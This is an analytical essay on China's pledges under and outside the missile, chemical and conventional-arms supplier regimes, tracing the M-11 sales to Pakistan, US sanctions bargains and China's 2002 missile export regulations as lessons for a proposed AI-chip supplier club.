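# China outside the missile, chemical and conventional-arms supplier regimes: its pledges, its practice, and what they suggest for an AI supplier club

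## What the supplier regimes are and where China stands in each

A supplier regime is a group of exporting states that agree, without a treaty, on which dangerous goods and technologies to restrict, and that carry out the agreement through their own laws. Of the four main regimes, the Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. China belongs only to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it has promised to follow the MTCR's rules and has written national export-control lists modelled on those of the regimes.

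China is therefore a major exporter that has committed to some of these rules only through its own pledges. Its exports since the early 1990s are probably the best evidence of how it treats a suppliers' agreement it has not joined. That question is relevant again because of proposals for a similar club of states that would restrict exports of advanced AI chips, computing power, models or know-how.

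### How a regime works

Members of a regime negotiate guidelines for deciding on exports and a control list of the items the guidelines cover. Each member then writes the list into its own law, so that a company needs a licence to export a listed item, and the member's own officials decide whether to grant it. Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes* describes the guidelines and control lists as politically but not legally binding.

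The missile regime (MTCR) has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. It makes no licensing decisions as a group and has no procedure for verifying that members comply. When one member has doubts about another's exports, the regime leaves the two to settle the matter bilaterally.

Under the "no-undercut" policy, a member that refuses a sale notifies the others, and any member considering a sale of the same item must first consult the member that refused. Without this policy, one country's refusal would let a competitor take the order. An outside supplier has no such duties and no regular access to the notices, so even a well-meaning one can unknowingly undercut a refusal.

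Decisions need consensus, so any member can veto a new list entry or a new member. Italy blocked India's application to the MTCR in October 2015, and India joined the following June after a deal with Italy, according to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, an overview by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes how a Russian veto kept several items off the Wassenaar lists, after which a growing number of states and the European Union adopted controls on those items on their own. A veto therefore delays a regime more than it stops the other members from acting. But admitting a state gives it that power indefinitely, which makes existing members careful about whom they let in.

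### The four regimes and China's place

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the oldest of the regimes. Seven supplier states set it up in response to India's 1974 nuclear test (SIPRI's publications disagree on whether it was founded in 1974 or 1975). Its members keep a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they export only under International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, a system of inspection and accounting. Since 1992 they have also had guidelines for dual-use nuclear goods. Brockmann and Héau counted 48 participating governments at the end of 2023. China has been one since 2004.

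In early 1984 a United Nations investigation found that the makers of the chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had bought precursor chemicals and equipment from several Western states. In response, Australia led the founding of the Australia Group in 1985. The group later extended its control lists to cover biological weapons. The Australia Group (2026) reports having 42 countries and the European Union as members.

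The G7 countries announced the MTCR in April 1987. It now has 35 members, called partners. Russia joined in 1995, and India is the newest member.

The Wassenaar Arrangement dates from 1996 and replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the Eastern bloc. Its stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms anywhere, and it names no adversary. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists 42 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States but not China.

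Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI wrote in June 2026 that China applied during the 2000s to join all three of the regimes it stands outside. They say the applications stalled because members still had concerns about Chinese proliferation, and that China's own interest then declined. The best documented application is the one to the MTCR in 2004.

| Regime | Subject | Founded | Members | China's status |
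|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 1974–75 | 48 (end of 2023) | Member since 2004 |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons and related dual-use items | 1985 | 42 countries and the EU (June 2026) | Outside; applied in the 2000s, according to SIPRI |
| MTCR | Missiles, drones and their technology | 1987 | 35 | Outside; applied in 2004; has pledged to apply the guidelines |
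| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 1996 | 42 (December 2025) | Outside; applied in the 2000s, according to SIPRI |

In a November 2025 white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that China participates in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and actively helps revise its guidelines and lists. It says only that China "maintains contacts" with the other three regimes, and the passage mentions neither the applications nor the missile pledge. The ministry also endorses the view of many developing countries that agreements open to all and negotiated by all are the best way to deal with proliferation, and it urges the three regimes to stay technical and not interfere with normal trade.

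Bromley and Maletta read the white paper as a sign that China recognises the regimes' essential role in setting standards. That seems right for the Nuclear Suppliers Group but generous for the others, especially since Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 China was still criticising the regimes at the United Nations, in thinly veiled terms, for restricting developing countries' access to technology for peaceful purposes.

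### The missile regime's rules

Most disputes over Chinese exports concern the MTCR's two texts. The Guidelines contain the rules for deciding on an export, and the Annex lists the items in two categories.

Category I covers the items of greatest concern, chiefly complete ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. Space launch vehicles that meet this threshold also count because, as the MTCR notes, their technology is virtually identical to that of ballistic missiles. The category also includes major subsystems such as rocket stages, engines, guidance sets and re-entry vehicles. A larger system that contains a Category I item is also Category I, unless that item cannot be separated, removed or copied.

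The MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer* set a strong presumption of denial for these exports, whatever the purpose of the sale. A government may approve one only on rare occasions. It must first obtain binding assurances from the buyer's government about how the buyer will use the item, and take responsibility for ensuring that the use does not change. The guidelines place an outright ban only on exporting factories for making Category I items.

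Category II covers everything else on the Annex. It includes components, materials and equipment, most of which have other uses, as well as complete missiles and drones that can fly 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far. Governments judge these exports case by case, weighing, among other things, the buyer's missile and space programmes and how much the item would add to them. Much of the later argument about Chinese companies concerns Category II goods, whose sale is not prohibited outright, and whether the exporting government reviewed the sale properly.

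Since 2003 the Guidelines have required members to have a catch-all control for goods that are on no list. Under this rule, an exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities have told the exporter that it may be meant for a missile able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows of such a use is supposed to report it to the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence.

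All this leaves a lot to national judgement, and the Guidelines describe the decision to export as the government's "sole and sovereign judgement". Members have used this latitude. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States decided in July 2020 to treat certain Category I drones as Category II if they flew slower than 800 km per hour, partly to sell more of them. This was one member's reinterpretation of rules the regime had not changed, and it is relevant to the complaint that China reads them loosely.

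#### Range against payload

The Category I threshold applies to what a missile can do, which may differ from what its maker advertises, because range and payload trade off. A missile with a lighter warhead flies further because its engine has less mass to accelerate, so it is moving faster when its fuel runs out.

Take an invented single-stage missile with 3,000 kg of propellant, 700 kg of structure and an 800 kg warhead. It weighs 4,500 kg at launch and 1,500 kg when the propellant has gone. The rocket equation gives its speed at that moment:

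v = c × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the two masses, and c is the effective exhaust speed, set low at 1,500 metres per second to allow roughly for drag and gravity. This gives a speed v of about 1,650 metres per second. Over short distances, a ballistic missile's maximum range is roughly v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. That comes to about 277 km, so a seller could truthfully advertise a range below 300 km.

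Reducing the warhead to 500 kg lowers the two masses to 4,200 kg and 1,200 kg, which raises the final speed to about 1,880 metres per second and the range to about 360 km. The same missile, with the same engine, is therefore "capable of" carrying 500 kg over 300 km and belongs in Category I. Real designs gain more or less range than this one, but a lighter warhead always increases it. Two governments can thus disagree about a single sale while both using correct numbers, because one cites the advertised range and the other cites the range at 500 kg.

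#### From nuclear weapons to all weapons of mass destruction

The 500 kg figure comes from the regime's original focus on nuclear weapons. Its founders defined a nuclear-capable missile as one that could carry 500 kg at least 300 km. Chemical and biological warheads can be much lighter, so a payload threshold alone would let through missiles well suited to carrying them.

The members therefore widened the regime's purpose to cover chemical and biological weapons as well, a change the MTCR dates to 1992. According to the U.S. government's notice *Missile Technology Control Regime*, Washington began applying the new Guidelines, which replaced those of 1987, on 7 January 1993. That date is more useful for judging exports. The revised Guidelines extend the strong presumption of denial to any missile, whatever its size and whether or not it is listed in the Annex, if the exporting government judges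 that the buyer intends to use it to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

This makes it harder to hold an outsider to its word. A promise to observe "the MTCR guidelines" covers less if it refers to the 1987 text than if it refers to the 1993 text, and it may not cover later revisions at all.

### Members, adherents and states that have made a pledge

Writers on supplier regimes use "adherent" in several senses, so China's position is easy to misdescribe. In the loose sense, an adherent is any state that promises to apply a regime's rules without being a member. It has no vote or seat at meetings.

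Since 2014 the MTCR has also had a formal adherent status. To obtain it, a state must write to the regime's contact point in Paris, confirm that its controls are consistent with the MTCR's Guidelines and Annex, and commit itself to controlling everything on the Annex. The commitment includes any later changes to either text, according to a plenary statement quoted in WorldECR's *Ringing the changes*. In return, the state gets briefings on list changes, meetings with the chair, invitations to technical outreach meetings and some of the presentations given to licensing and enforcement experts. The MTCR recognises Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. It has no observer status, so a state that wants more has to seek full membership.

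China has pledged to follow the MTCR guidelines but is not a recognised adherent, and the more careful sources make that distinction. NTI names the four recognised adherents, adds Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as having adhered less formally, and lists China separately as a country that has agreed to apply the guidelines and whose membership application is still under review. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, likewise says that China is "not an MTCR partner" but has agreed to adhere to the export guidelines. "Adhere" here does not mean that China holds the formal status of adherent. What the pledge covers depends on the words China used and on what the other side understood by them.

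Membership brings many benefits that a pledge does not. Members take part in every decision. They exchange information on suspicious procurement and licensing, and they cooperate to stop particular shipments, which an exporting government acting alone may never hear about. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also counts legitimacy as a benefit, because membership can make a country's own long-range missiles more acceptable to other members, which may have been part of the attraction for India.

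Membership does not, however, entitle a state to buy foreign rocket technology. The Guidelines do not distinguish between exports to members and exports to outsiders, and the partners have affirmed that no member has to supply another.

### How US law gave the rules a penalty

The MTCR is voluntary and has no means of punishing anyone. In 1990 the United States wrote the regime's list of controlled items, the MTCR Annex, into its own sanctions law. The U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons* requires the President to impose sanctions on a foreign company or individual that knowingly trades in Annex items and thereby contributes to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". These sanctions can apply to companies in countries that never agreed to the list.

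The penalty depends on the item's category. For a Category II item, the offender loses US government contracts and US export licences related to missile technology for two years. For a Category I item, it loses all US government contracts and all licences for items on the US Munitions List for at least two years. If the President finds that the sale contributed substantially to a missile programme, the United States must also bar imports of the offender's products for at least two years.

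Members get substantial relief from the sanctions, which generally do not apply to an export that an MTCR adherent has authorised under its own laws. The sanctions can also lapse if an adherent prosecutes the offender to the US government's satisfaction. If a French and a Chinese company each sold the same guidance component to the same non-member, both with licences from their own governments, the French company would be exempt, but the Chinese company would be exempt only if the United States considered China an adherent.

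The U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents* and the definitions that follow it cover every member, plus any country that applies the MTCR's standards under an international understanding to which the United States is a party. This definition of "adherent" is wider than the regime's because it includes members, but narrower because a unilateral declaration does not qualify. Congress tightened the law in 1999, so even a formal understanding would no longer automatically exempt the exports that worried Washington from sanctions. Under any understanding reached after the start of 2000, the other country must either agree specifically not to make those sales or accept that the United States may still impose sanctions for them.

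Another definition fits China closely without naming it. In a non-market economy outside the former Warsaw Pact, the "person" liable to sanctions includes all government activity in missile development and production, and all government activity affecting electronics, space systems and military aircraft. A single sale by a state-owned exporter can therefore, in principle, expose a large part of the state's high-technology industry to sanctions.

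The President may waive the sanctions after finding that a waiver is essential to national security and giving Congress 45 working days' notice. American negotiators could therefore offer a waiver to a non-member government that wanted the penalties lifted, in exchange for a promise about its future exports.

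## The M-11 missiles for Pakistan and the pledges of 1992, 1994 and 2000

In 1992, 1994 and 2000, the United States gave up missile sanctions on China in return for a promise about Chinese exports. All three bargains arose largely from China's sale of the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, to Pakistan. The fullest account of the talks is Medeiros's (2002) doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, which draws on interviews with officials of both governments. The most reliable guide to the dates is Kan's (2015) report for the US Congress, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

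### A missile made for export

In the 1980s the Chinese government cut its military orders and told the arms industry to earn its own money. Base 066, a missile plant, began work on the M-11 in 1985, hoping to earn foreign currency. China showed the missile at an arms fair in Chile in 1988, before its first test flight. The M-11 burned solid fuel and was carried on a road vehicle. China advertised a range of 290 km with an 800 kg warhead, just under the MTCR's 300 km threshold. A larger export missile, the M-9, could fly 600 km, and Syria had paid a deposit for it by mid-1988.

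In mid-1990 US intelligence concluded that China had sold Pakistan one M-11 training missile and a launcher, which suggested that a larger delivery would follow. China denied the sale, but in May 1991 Chinese leaders told an American envoy that they had sold Pakistan some "short-range tactical missiles", which they said fell below the MTCR's limits.

President George H. W. Bush announced sanctions that month, and they took effect on 25 June 1991. They barred two state-owned exporters from buying American goods on the MTCR Annex for two years: the China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, which sold missiles, and the China Great Wall Industry Corporation, which also sold satellite launches. Bush separately stopped sales of high-performance computers to China and halted new licences to send American satellites there for launch.

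### The first pledge, 1991–92

China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, had said in March 1991 that an agreement "reached among some other countries" could not impose obligations on China. By November he was ready to negotiate. The Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping needed better relations with Washington to end the isolation that followed the Tiananmen killings of June 1989 and to restart his economic reforms. The visit by James Baker, the US Secretary of State, was the first public one by a senior American official since the killings.

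In the last hours of the visit the two men agreed on a text. Baker announced that China "intended to adhere to the guidelines and parameters of the MTCR", and that the United States understood this to cover both the M-9 and the M-11. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. Washington wanted a firmer, written commitment, and Bush asked the Chinese premier, Li Peng, for a letter when they met at the United Nations in January 1992. The classified letter arrived in February.

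Medeiros writes that Washington lifted the sanctions later that month, but Yuan (2002), in *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy*, dates the waiver to 23 March 1992. The March date fits better with later testimony by Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, who said that an event in November 1992 came less than eight months after the sanctions were lifted. Once Washington had lifted them, China publicly confirmed Baker's wording.

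In that wording, "parameters" meant the range and payload figures. The text did not mention the Annex, so it was unclear whether the pledge covered components. The pledge applied only to the 1987 Guidelines then in force, and China never accepted the wider 1993 version.

The pledge that ended the sanctions may not have covered the M-11 either, even though that missile had prompted them. Baker told Congress that the Chinese had "specifically" agreed to apply the guidelines to it. In his memoirs he recalled that Qian had objected to "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe", which left room for some Chinese organisation to cheat. In 1998 he told Medeiros that the pledge clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11.

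In return, Washington lifted the sanctions, which reopened the trade in computers and satellites. It also gave Chinese leaders recognition when they badly wanted to be received again. Qian visited the White House, Baker went to Beijing, and Li Peng met the President.

### The F-16s and the delivery of November 1992

For most of 1992 China seems to have kept its pledge, however the pledge is interpreted. It cancelled the M-9 contract with Syria and took no further steps to supply M-11s to Pakistan.

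In September Bush, who was well behind in the presidential race, announced at a Texas aircraft factory that the United States would sell 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory. In a 1982 joint communiqué, the United States had promised not to raise its arms sales to Taiwan above recent levels in quantity or quality, and to reduce them over time. The F-16s were worth $5.8 billion and a generation newer than the fighters Taiwan was flying.

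Two months later, according to Oehler, China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan. They reportedly arrived in crates at the Sargodha air base. China denied the delivery.

Medeiros thinks China probably shipped the missiles in retaliation for the F-16 sale. Kan thinks the transfer had probably been planned beforehand and would have gone ahead regardless. The evidence for retaliation is mostly the timing, and the contract with Pakistan predated the F-16 sale. Medeiros himself supposes the missiles were ready to ship. The most likely explanation is that the F-16 sale removed a reason for holding back a delivery China already owed a close ally.

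After 1992, Chinese negotiators routinely linked missile exports to American arms sales to Taiwan. Medeiros found three versions of the argument. In one, China would respect American security concerns when the United States respected China's. In another, a loose American reading of the 1982 communiqué entitled China to an equally loose reading of its missile promise. In the third, Chinese military officers argued that arming Pakistan kept a balance with India, just as Washington claimed to be keeping one between Taiwan and the mainland. In 2002 an unnamed foreign ministry official told the Associated Press that arms sales to Taiwan were "also a kind of proliferation".

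The linkage nearly led to a deal in 1998, when American and Chinese officials discussed limiting missile defences for Taiwan in exchange for an end to Chinese missile cooperation with Iran. The Americans offered to withhold only the systems that intercept missiles at high altitude. China wanted all missile defence cooperation with Taiwan to stop, and the two sides reached no deal. Because China had made its promises to one government, it could refuse to carry them out in response to that government's actions on matters unrelated to missile exports.

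### The sanctions of 1993 and the pledge of 1994

On 24 August 1993 the new Clinton administration imposed sanctions for a lesser transfer than the one Oehler later described. The State Department found that Chinese organisations had sent Pakistan M-11 components, which are Category II items. It judged the evidence too weak to show that complete missiles had arrived, but the CIA disagreed.

China's response suggests that it saw its pledge as conditional. A senior diplomat pointed out that China had given the pledge in exchange for the lifting of the 1991 sanctions, and said that now that sanctions were back, the government had "no alternatives but to reconsider" it.

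Within a month Washington offered to waive the new sanctions in exchange for a more binding commitment, but China did not reply. In December 1993 President Clinton approved the sale of a supercomputer and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions, which let two satellites go to China. Talks resumed in January 1994 but made no progress. In June Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record. That autumn China proposed its own solution for the first time.

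The result was a joint statement on 4 October 1994, in which China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km. The United States waived the sanctions on 1 November. The promise was stricter than the MTCR in one respect, because it banned these exports outright, while the MTCR sets only a strong presumption of denial.

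#### What "inherently capable" meant

The statement defined the phrase by the energy a missile can generate. The ban applies if that energy is enough to carry 500 kg for 300 km, "regardless of its demonstrated or advertised combination of range and payload". American negotiators wanted this language because China had argued that the M-11 fell below the threshold, citing its advertised range of 290 km with an 800 kg payload.

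The M-11 needed only about 30 metres per second more speed to cross the 300 km line. By the rough formula used earlier, in which range is the square of the speed divided by g, a missile that flies 290 km has reached about 1,687 metres per second when its fuel runs out, and one that flies 300 km has reached about 1,716. The hypothetical missile in the earlier example gained about 230 metres per second when its warhead was cut from 800 kg to 500 kg. The M-11's real masses were different, but the margin is so wide that any plausible design would gain enough speed from the same cut to fly 300 km.

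#### Was the M-11 a Category I missile?

China had argued in 1991 that the M-11 was not a Category I missile, but the United States eventually decided that it was. In September 1999 the US National Intelligence Council stated in a public report that Pakistan had M-11s supplied by China, and in 2000 the administration formally determined that Chinese organisations had transferred complete missiles. It then sanctioned Pakistan's defence ministry and its Upper Atmosphere Research Commission for taking part in a Category I transfer (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*).

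The M-11's calculated range with a 500 kg payload, which is the MTCR's test, leaves little doubt that the United States was right to call it a Category I missile, though China could reasonably argue otherwise from the advertised figures. Exporting it in November 1992 did not clearly break China's word, because China had not yet accepted the "inherently capable" standard and Baker recalled that the first pledge probably left the M-11 out.

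Washington took eight years to reach its finding, officially because the intelligence was weak. But a Category I finding carried much heavier penalties than the sanctions of 1991 and 1993, and an administration that wanted good relations with Beijing had little reason to hurry. Washington waived the penalties when it made the finding.

### From missiles to factories

After 1994 China stopped exporting complete missiles above the MTCR threshold, but Chinese companies kept helping Pakistan make its own. In 1994 Chinese technicians checked the M-11s in Pakistan, and Chinese instructors trained Pakistani soldiers to operate them. Construction of a missile factory at Rawalpindi reportedly began the next year, using Chinese blueprints and equipment, under a contract signed about ten years earlier. The factory produced a Pakistani version of the M-11.

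The 1994 statement covered ground-to-ground missiles but did not mention the parts or machinery for making them. The Carnegie Endowment's *China's Progress on Proliferation* (2001) noted that it was still unclear whether China's restraint extended to anything other than complete ground-to-ground missiles, such as components and technology. China had accepted a stricter rule than the regime's for finished missiles but no clear rule for missile factories, the one export that the Guidelines ban outright.

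When American officials protested in 1995, the Chinese told them for the first time that "guidelines and parameters" did not include the Annex. They added that China had never accepted the 1993 revision. The State Department nevertheless said in a 1996 fact sheet that China's commitment was consistent with the "Guidelines and Annex". By 2000, according to a Senate committee report that Kan cites, the department was telling Congress that China had agreed to the Guidelines but not the Annex.

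In Medeiros's view, American officials habitually accepted vague assurances from China, described them at home as broad ones, and then accused China of violating the broad version. His criticism is fair, but China contributed to the problem by giving assurances in private and defining them only after someone complained.

#### The South Asia statement of 1998

A further pledge, often left out of short accounts, closed much of the gap. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, China pledged at the Beijing summit that June to prevent exports of equipment, materials or technology "that could in any way assist" either country's nuclear-capable ballistic missiles. While in China, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence, "two Chinas", or Taiwan's membership in organisations open only to states, a statement China had badly wanted.

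China did not keep to the broader wording for long. Gary Samore, who handled non-proliferation on Clinton's National Security Council, told Medeiros that Chinese firms began to "ramp up" their help to Pakistan's missile programmes in late 1998. By 2000 they were also helping with the Shaheen-2, a two-stage, medium-range missile. Chinese officials replied that the aid had gone only to missiles that could not carry nuclear weapons, and gave the M-11 as an example. That is hard to reconcile with the pledge they signed in 1994, because its 500 kg and 300 km figures are the MTCR's own measure of a nuclear-capable missile.

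Medeiros attributes the reversal mainly to the collapse in relations with Washington in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets and NATO aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Samore's date of November 1998 does not fit this explanation well, because relations were still good then and China had just handed over a detailed list of questions about joining the MTCR. India's nuclear tests, which Medeiros mentions as a probable further motive, fit that date better. China's ties with Pakistan probably mattered more here than anything Washington had done.

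### The pledge of November 2000

By 2000 the United States was close to imposing sanctions over a pattern of transfers that one official told Scoblic was becoming intolerable. After months of negotiation, the Chinese foreign ministry declared on 21 November that China had "no intention of assisting, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. The statement defined these missiles by the MTCR's thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, which ruled out the argument that the M-11 was not covered.

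In the statement, China also promised to publish a comprehensive list of missile-related and dual-use items, including components, that needed an export licence, and to take special care even over items not on the list. It did not issue the list and regulations until August 2002.

The statement's omissions were narrower than before but still important. It did not name the MTCR or promise to copy its Annex, and it gave no date beyond "at an early date". It covered ballistic missiles for nuclear weapons, but not cruise missiles or missiles intended for chemical or biological warheads. It also did not address contracts already signed.

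In return, and within the hour, the State Department waived the sanctions due for past Chinese help to missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran, including the complete M-11s. It also agreed to resume processing licences for satellite launches, which it had suspended in February, and to discuss extending the agreement under which China launched American satellites. The United States imposed sanctions on Pakistani and Iranian organisations for the same transfers, but these had little economic effect because both countries were already under other sanctions.

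A new US president was about to take office, and Chinese leaders wanted to start on good terms with whoever it was. One Chinese official told Medeiros that the pressure to settle had come far more from within China's government than from the Americans.

### Twelve shipments and the old contracts

In August 2001 the *Washington Times* reported that a Chinese company had delivered 12 shipments of components for Pakistan's Shaheen-1 and Shaheen-2 missiles early that year. On 1 September the State Department imposed two-year sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for transferring Category II items.

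China denied the allegation and said that its investigations had found nothing. In talks it had also argued that the November 2000 promise applied only to new contracts, an exemption for earlier deals known as grandfathering. That argument fits poorly with the denial, because a government does not need an exemption for shipments that never took place.

The United States rejected the exemption. One of its conditions for lifting the sanctions was that China drop the argument, and in February 2002 the National Security Advisor, Condoleezza Rice, said China should stop "grandfathering" contracts from before November 2000. On an ordinary reading, a promise not to assist any country "in any way" includes assistance under an old contract.

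Still, the American negotiators had had plenty of warning. In December 1987, weeks after China gave an assurance about Silkworm anti-ship missiles for Iran, another shipment arrived, and Chinese officials privately explained that it belonged to an old contract. In 2000 the Americans accepted a text that left open whether existing contracts were exempt. Such an exemption is also very hard for outsiders to police, because only the seller and the buyer can see the dates and contents of the contracts. A long contract for building and supplying a missile factory can cover years of deliveries.

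### The satellite-launch bargain

China also had complaints about unkept terms, and the best justified was about satellites. American companies built most of the satellites that China hoped to launch for paying customers, and China could not launch those without US export licences. The Reagan administration first agreed to allow such launches in September 1988, partly in return for a Chinese assurance about medium-range missiles in the Middle East. Each launch earned $15 million to $30 million, which was meant to give China's aerospace companies, which made both rockets and missiles, a better business than selling missiles.

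After Tiananmen, each satellite needed a presidential waiver, and the waivers became part of the missile negotiations. Bush approved three satellites in December 1989, when China restated its assurance about the Middle East. He blocked new satellites in 1991 and resumed approvals in 1992. Clinton used satellites again in 1993 to restart talks. Yuan counted 20 waivers between 1989 and 2001.

In 1998 the administration proposed its largest package yet, with more launches, a blanket waiver and American support for Chinese membership in the MTCR. In exchange it wanted effective export controls and an end to missile aid for a list of countries. China rejected the offer. Medeiros thinks the Americans misjudged the problem, because by then Chinese leaders saw missile exports as a political issue linked to Taiwan that launch fees could not resolve.

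The reopening promised in November 2000 hardly happened. Washington had agreed only to process licence applications, not to approve them, and according to Kan the last presidential waiver for a satellite dates from 1998. The sanctions of September 2001 then closed the trade altogether. They named a single metallurgical equipment company, but the broad definition of a "person" in US law extended the ban on missile-related licences to all Chinese government activity in space systems. The launch agreement expired at the end of 2001. China could reasonably say that it had received very little of this part of what the United States had offered. The United States could answer that the deliveries to Pakistan had come first, and the waiver of the older sanctions, which was worth much more, remained in force.

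### The rules and who wrote them

Chinese officials also objected to the MTCR itself. When a reporter asked in 2000 why China did not join, since its new promise copied the regime's figures, an embassy spokesman replied that there was no "rush" and that other countries had drawn up the MTCR without China. Hua Di, a former Chinese missile engineer, had set out the complaint in 1991. Western governments began negotiating the regime in secret in 1983, and China began developing its export missiles in 1984. The rules, published in 1987, restricted one of the few weapons in which Chinese industry could compete.

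Hua and others added that the rules did not cover strike aircraft, even though an aircraft can deliver a heavier load more accurately than an M-11. The F-16s for Taiwan were an example. Chinese critics also noted that the United States supplied Trident missiles to Britain without difficulty.

The complaint about aircraft is a good one, and the MTCR's defenders have mostly answered that missiles are harder to stop. All this helps explain why, judging by Medeiros's interviews and reading, hardly anyone in the Chinese government wanted the promises for their own sake. They were things to trade with Washington, and nobody in Beijing lost much if a company ignored them. Still, China chose to give the promises, and none of this excuses breaking them.

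### Did the pledges change what China exported?

Medeiros concludes that American pressure produced modest results. China sold to fewer customers and shifted from complete missiles to components and know-how, but it continued to give Pakistan and Iran substantial help. His evidence allows a closer test by comparing each export with the promise in force at the time.

| Export | Did a pledge cover it? | What China did |
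|---|---|---|
| M-9 missiles for Syria, 1991–92 | Yes | Cancelled the contract |
| Complete M-11s for Pakistan, November 1992 | Disputed | Delivered 34, according to Oehler |
| Complete missiles over the threshold, after October 1994 | Yes | Stopped exporting them |
| Components and factory equipment for Pakistan, 1994–98 | No, on China's reading | Went on supplying them |
| Missile technology for Pakistan, from late 1998 | Yes, under the South Asia statement | Increased the supply |
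| Components for Pakistan, 2001 | Yes, unless old contracts were exempt | Supplied them, according to the United States |

The cancelled Syrian contract is the best evidence that a pledge could work. The promise plainly covered the M-9, and China gave up the sale even though the missile was ready to sell and the customer had paid a deposit. The end of complete-missile exports is weaker evidence, because the business was failing for other reasons. The Iran–Iraq War had ended, cheap Russian weapons had become plentiful, and the Gulf War had made Chinese weapons look bad. The government had also capped profits on arms exports at 5 per cent. Bondaz, Liu and Maitre (2021), in *The Hague Code of Conduct and China*, found that China's exports of complete ballistic missiles were relatively rare and mostly earlier than 1994. The buyers were states with no declared nuclear programme, and the study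 calls Pakistan a clear exception.

Up to 1998, China for the most part kept to the letter of its promises and exploited whatever they left out. The South Asia statement doesn't fit that pattern. It covered technology in broad terms, named Pakistan, and came from a summit that both presidents considered a success, yet the aid increased within months. Precise wording seems to have worked when the customer was Syria, but with Pakistan it only changed the form of the help.

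China's shift from delivering missiles to helping Pakistan make them was a mixed gain, because a factory with trained staff can keep adding to Pakistan's stock in a way that a delivery of 34 missiles cannot. In February 2001, three months after China's most detailed promise, the CIA reported that Pakistan, with Chinese assistance, was moving rapidly towards serial production of solid-fuel short-range missiles.

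## China's own control lists, from the 2002 missile regulations to today

Before 2002, China had no published law implementing its missile promises. The government had carried them out by "administrative means", according to the *Briefing by Director General Liu Jieyi on New Export Controls for Missiles* (2002), a foreign ministry press conference. In practice this meant internal orders, so a company that wanted to sell a gyroscope abroad had no public list to check.

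China took 21 months to produce the list it had promised in November 2000. Premier Zhu Rongji signed the regulations on 22 August 2002. Three days later Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, arrived in Beijing to help prepare a presidential summit (Gordon 2002, *China Issues Missile Export Controls*). Liu told reporters that the government had published the rules that day because they were ready. But the timing was probably deliberate, since China had also issued its 1997 nuclear export rules shortly before a summit with the United States.

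### The regulations of August 2002

The *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Export Control of Missiles* (English translation from the China Atomic Energy Authority) have 24 articles and a two-part control list. They require a licence to export any listed item. "Export" includes gifts, exhibitions, scientific cooperation, technical assistance and services, and "technology" includes blueprints, training and working knowledge. As written, the rules cover the kind of help with missile factories that Chinese companies gave Pakistan in the 1990s, which the 1994 pledge did not mention.

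Part I of the list covers mostly the same items as the MTCR's Category I: complete missiles, space launch vehicles and drones above the same threshold of 500 kg payload and 300 km range, their main subsystems, and the factories for making them. China treats all these as arms, and only state-designated companies may sell them.

Part II lists dual-use items, such as propellant ingredients, gyroscopes, special steels, wind tunnels and machines for winding carbon fibre. If the buyer wants an item for military use, the arms-export rules apply to it too. For a civilian sale, the exporter registers with the trade ministry and submits the contract, technical specifications, and certificates naming the end user and end use. The buyer must guarantee not to use the item for any other purpose, and not to pass it on without the Chinese government's consent.

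The ministry has 45 working days to decide. If the sale would significantly affect state security or the public interest, the ministry must refer the application to the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The deadline then no longer applies. The ministry can later suspend or revoke a licence if the buyer breaks the guarantee or a risk of proliferation appears. Exporting without a licence can lead to prosecution or, in lesser cases, a fine of one to five times the illegal income.

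When a reporter asked about the grandfathering of earlier contracts, Liu answered that every relevant export would need a licence from 22 August, and that contracts were not "something relevant". Old contracts therefore lost their automatic exemption, but officials could still license deliveries under them.

#### The catch-all control

Article 16 extends the licence requirement to unlisted goods when the exporter "knows or should know" that the buyer will use them directly in a programme to develop missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction. China adopted this rule a year before the MTCR required its members to have one. The "should know" standard is also stricter than the MTCR's test, which depends on what the exporter actually knows or has been told by the authorities.

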